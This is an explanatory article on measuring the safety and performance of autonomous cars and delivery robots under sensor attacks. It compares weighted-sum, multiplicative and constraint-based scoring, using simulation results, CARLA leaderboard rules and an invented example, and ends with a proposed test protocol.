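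The experiment had six situations with 15 runs each. In one attack, the software added a ghost obstacle to light traffic. In the other, it made an oncoming car in moderate traffic appear to be driving aggressively.

| Situation | Runs in which the monitor found a choice unsafe | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Light traffic with a ghost obstacle | 13 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
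| Moderate traffic | 3 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Moderate traffic with a forged trajectory | 9 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Cars arriving from several directions | 5 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Pedestrian crossing | 4 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The model braked for the ghost even though the camera image did not show it. Sometimes it braked so abruptly that the monitor classified the braking itself as unsafe, and the emergency brake then came on. Harsh braking and acceleration were most common when the model reacted to the ghost and during emergency stops.

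The forged trajectory mostly made the car wait much longer than necessary. In three runs, the car never found a gap it classified as safe and stood still until the simulation ended. If none of these runs also involved a collision, the attack caused 6 of the 15 runs to fail, and a test that counted only collisions would have missed half of the failures.

The experiment had too few runs to show reliably how often the attacks cause collisions. If the forged trajectory had no effect on collisions, at least three of four collisions among the 30 runs in moderate traffic would fall in the attacked group about 30% of the time. In light traffic there were no collisions, but that is consistent with a true collision rate of up to 18%. But the number of runs with unsafe choices rose from 1 to 13 after the ghost appeared, an increase far too large to be a coincidence.

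Srinivasan and colleagues also give an overall collision rate of 8.9%. That figure depends on how many of the situations involved attacks and how often they ran each situation. Similarly, average crossing time depends on when the simulation stops if some cars never cross. If 12 cars take 20 seconds each and three remain stuck, the average is 28 seconds when the simulation stops after one minute and 76 seconds when it stops after five. Researchers should therefore report the share of unfinished trips separately.

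### Adding and multiplying the measures

Engineers often want to combine several measurements into a single score to rank designs. The simplest way is a weighted sum, which multiplies each measurement by its importance and adds the results. In *Systematic assessment of cyber-physical security of lane keeping control system*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) used weighted sums to combine related measurements of a car's position in its lane and of its passengers' comfort. They tested a lane-keeping system with a real car control unit connected to a simulated road.

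Their results show why one measurement is not enough. Attacks on the car's sideways acceleration reading mainly made the ride uncomfortable. Freezing the car's reading of its distance from the lane centre caused the largest tracking errors but had almost no effect on comfort.

Wang and colleagues set a limit for each of three totals (tracking, comfort and stability). In one version of their security test, a car passes if the three totals, each divided by its limit, add up to no more than 1. They also multiply the three fractions to get a damage index, with higher values meaning more damage. The two methods can give conflicting results. If all three fractions are 0.3, the sum is 0.9 and the car passes, with an index of 0.027. If tracking is at 1.2 times its limit and the other two fractions are 0.1, the sum is 1.4 and the car fails, but its index is only 0.012 because the low comfort and stability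 fractions offset the serious tracking error.

The best-known metric that multiplies safety and performance is the driving score on the public leaderboard of the CARLA simulator, which multiplies the percentage of the route that a car completes by a penalty factor. *LangProp* (2024) describes an older version that multiplied the score by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian and by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle. Because each collision removed a share of the whole score, a car could lose more points by continuing than it gained from the extra distance.

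CARLA reports that teams discovered this and looked for the best moment to stop instead of trying to finish. In March 2025 it changed the penalty factor to

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

where $n_j$ is the number of infractions of type $j$ and $c_j$ their severity. The severity is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.7 for hitting a vehicle, according to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*.

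The effect is easy to see for a car that hits another vehicle in every quarter of its route.

| Share of the route completed | Older score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15.0 | 14.7 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 20.8 |
| 75% | 16.2 | 24.2 |
| 100% | 13.0 | 26.3 |

Under the older rule, the car scored best by stopping halfway, whereas under the new one, a car whose infractions are evenly spread always gains points by continuing. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that no car scored more than 6.8 out of 100 on Leaderboard 2.0, which also multiplied its penalties, so researchers were comparing designs on a small part of the scale. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses a normalised score that avoids the drop in scores on long routes, and also reports the share of driving situations that the car handled correctly.

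The new formula removes one incentive to stop but can encourage a car to take risks. Suppose a car has completed 90% of its route without an infraction, and the last 10% includes a crowded crossing. If it stops, it scores 90. If it continues, it scores 100 without a collision and 50 after hitting one pedestrian. If it continues with a chance $p$ of hitting a pedestrian, its expected score is $100 - 50p$, which is higher than 90 whenever $p$ is below 20%, so a team that wanted the best average score would send the car through the crossing even if it would hit someone once in six attempts.

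### Three controllers for a delivery robot

An example with invented numbers shows how the choice of method can decide which design ranks best. A company is comparing three controllers for a slow delivery robot. Over 1,000 trips, it counts collisions with people, most of which cause only bruises, and measures the average delay per trip.

| Controller | Collisions, no attack | Delay, no attack | Collisions, attack | Delay, attack |
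|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 3 min | 2 | 12 min |
| Fast | 3 | 1 min | 8 | 4 min |
| Outdated | 4 | 2 min | 9 | 6 min |

The outdated controller is worse than the fast one on both measures, with and without an attack, so the company can reject it without deciding how much a collision matters. The other two form the *Pareto front*, the set of designs that cannot be improved on one measure without getting worse on the other. Finding the Pareto front rules out the clearly inferior designs, but someone still has to choose among the rest.

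For a weighted sum, the company must decide how many minutes of delay are as bad as one collision. If that number is $M$, the total loss over 1,000 trips is

$$L = M \times \text{collisions} + 1000 \times \text{average delay}$$

and the controller with the lowest total wins.

| Minutes per collision ($M$) | Attack? | Cautious | Fast | Outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | No | 3,500 | **2,500** | 4,000 |
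| 500 | Yes | 13,000 | **8,000** | 10,500 |
| 1,200 | No | **4,200** | 4,600 | 6,800 |
| 1,200 | Yes | 14,400 | **13,600** | 16,800 |
| 2,000 | No | **5,000** | 7,000 | 10,000 |
| 2,000 | Yes | **16,000** | 20,000 | 24,000 |

The fast controller ranks higher if a collision counts as 500 minutes, and the cautious one does if it counts as 2,000. At 1,200 minutes, the attack reverses the ranking because it adds so much delay to the cautious robot's trips. A company that tested its robots only in normal conditions would then choose the cautious controller, and one that expected constant attacks would choose the fast one.

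Using a weighted sum can also rule out a reasonable compromise. Suppose a fourth controller has 2.2 collisions and a delay of 2.2 minutes without an attack. No other controller beats it on both measures, so it belongs on the Pareto front. But it has a lower total than the cautious controller only if $M$ is below about 667, and a lower total than the fast controller only if $M$ is above 1,500. No value of $M$ satisfies both conditions, so this controller can never have the lowest total.

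One way to treat safety as a constraint is to set a safety limit and choose the best-performing controller that meets it. If the company allows at most 2.5 collisions in normal use, the cautious controller and the compromise both qualify, and the company chooses the compromise because its delay is shorter. The result depends on the limit and on the conditions in which it applies. With a limit of three collisions in normal use, the company would choose the fast controller. If the same limit applies during attacks, only the cautious controller among the original three qualifies.

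If the company allows no collisions, only a robot that never leaves the depot qualifies. It therefore needs to set a minimum level of service as well as a safety limit, as in Liu and colleagues' 30% rule.

### A test protocol

A fair comparison starts by testing the same machine on the same routes and in the same traffic without an attack. The testers should decide in advance what to measure, how many collisions they will accept and how much service the machine must deliver. Otherwise they can choose how to weight safety against performance after seeing which design each choice favours.

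Testers should then run separate attacks that aim to cause collisions, delay and discomfort. Each attack should have the same resources, such as the same equipment or the same limit on how far it can change a sensor reading. The attacker should also know the defence and adapt to it, as in the proposed trials of false spoken warnings. The results from Xu and colleagues are another reason to test against an attacker who adapts.

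Some tests should combine an attack with an ordinary fault. Li, Liu and Li (2025) point out in *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* that existing methods mostly analyse faults and attacks in parallel. They prove in their model that the chance of both failures happening together rises as they become more dependent. Suppose a sensor fails on 1% of trips and an attack succeeds on 1%. If the two are independent, they coincide on one trip in 10,000. But if the attack succeeds only when the sensor has already failed, they coincide on one trip in 100. The model does not give the strength of this dependence in real cars, so testers have to measure it.

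Like those trials, the tests should mix real and fake hazards and count the errors on each separately. In a test with 90 fake hazards and 10 real ones, a machine that ignores everything is correct 90% of the time but misses every real hazard. With separate figures, an operator who expects a different mix can also recalculate the result. The testers should also distinguish a full stop from a call for help. The disruption success rate used for household robots does not make this distinction.

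As with real robotaxi stoppages, the count should include crashes among the vehicles behind and delays to emergency services. CARLA's leaderboard penalises failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, but the penalty is the same as for running a red light and does not depend on how long the emergency vehicle waits.

Testers should keep measuring until normal service returns, because a short attack can have lasting effects. The lane-keeping system that Wang and colleagues tested recovered within three seconds, but a robotaxi company may take months, as Baidu did in Wuhan after its cars stopped. Testers should also report results from the attack period separately, since Wang and colleagues note that including more normal driving in the average makes an attack look less harmful.

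### The case for keeping safety separate

A score that combines safety and performance can rank a more dangerous system above a safer one. On the CARLA leaderboard, a car that drives too slowly for the surrounding traffic can receive a penalty of up to 0.4 in each quarter of its route, or 1.6 in total. With the full penalty and no other mistakes, it scores 100/2.6, or about 38. A car that keeps up with traffic but hits a pedestrian scores 50. The leaderboard is a research competition, but a regulator who used a similar formula could approve the more dangerous car.

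Short tests make this problem worse because collisions are much rarer than delays. Without an attack, the fast delivery robot has three collisions in 1,000 trips, so there is about a 41% chance that it would have none in a test of 300 trips. The same test would measure its average delay quite accurately, so a combined score would mostly reflect speed.

The people who benefit from a faster trip are often not the people it puts at risk. For example, a passenger may save a minute while a pedestrian is injured. Combining time savings and injuries into a single score assumes that enough minutes saved for passengers can compensate for a pedestrian's injury.

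A separate safety limit also implies how much delay is worth accepting to prevent a collision, as supporters of a single score can point out. A company that chooses the cautious robot over the fast one in normal use accepts 2,000 extra minutes of delay to prevent two collisions, so it values preventing each one at 1,000 minutes or more. But when safety and performance are reported separately, anyone can calculate that figure and object to it, while the weights in a single score can hide it.

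A separate safety figure should also include injuries caused by delay, such as harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a stopped car.
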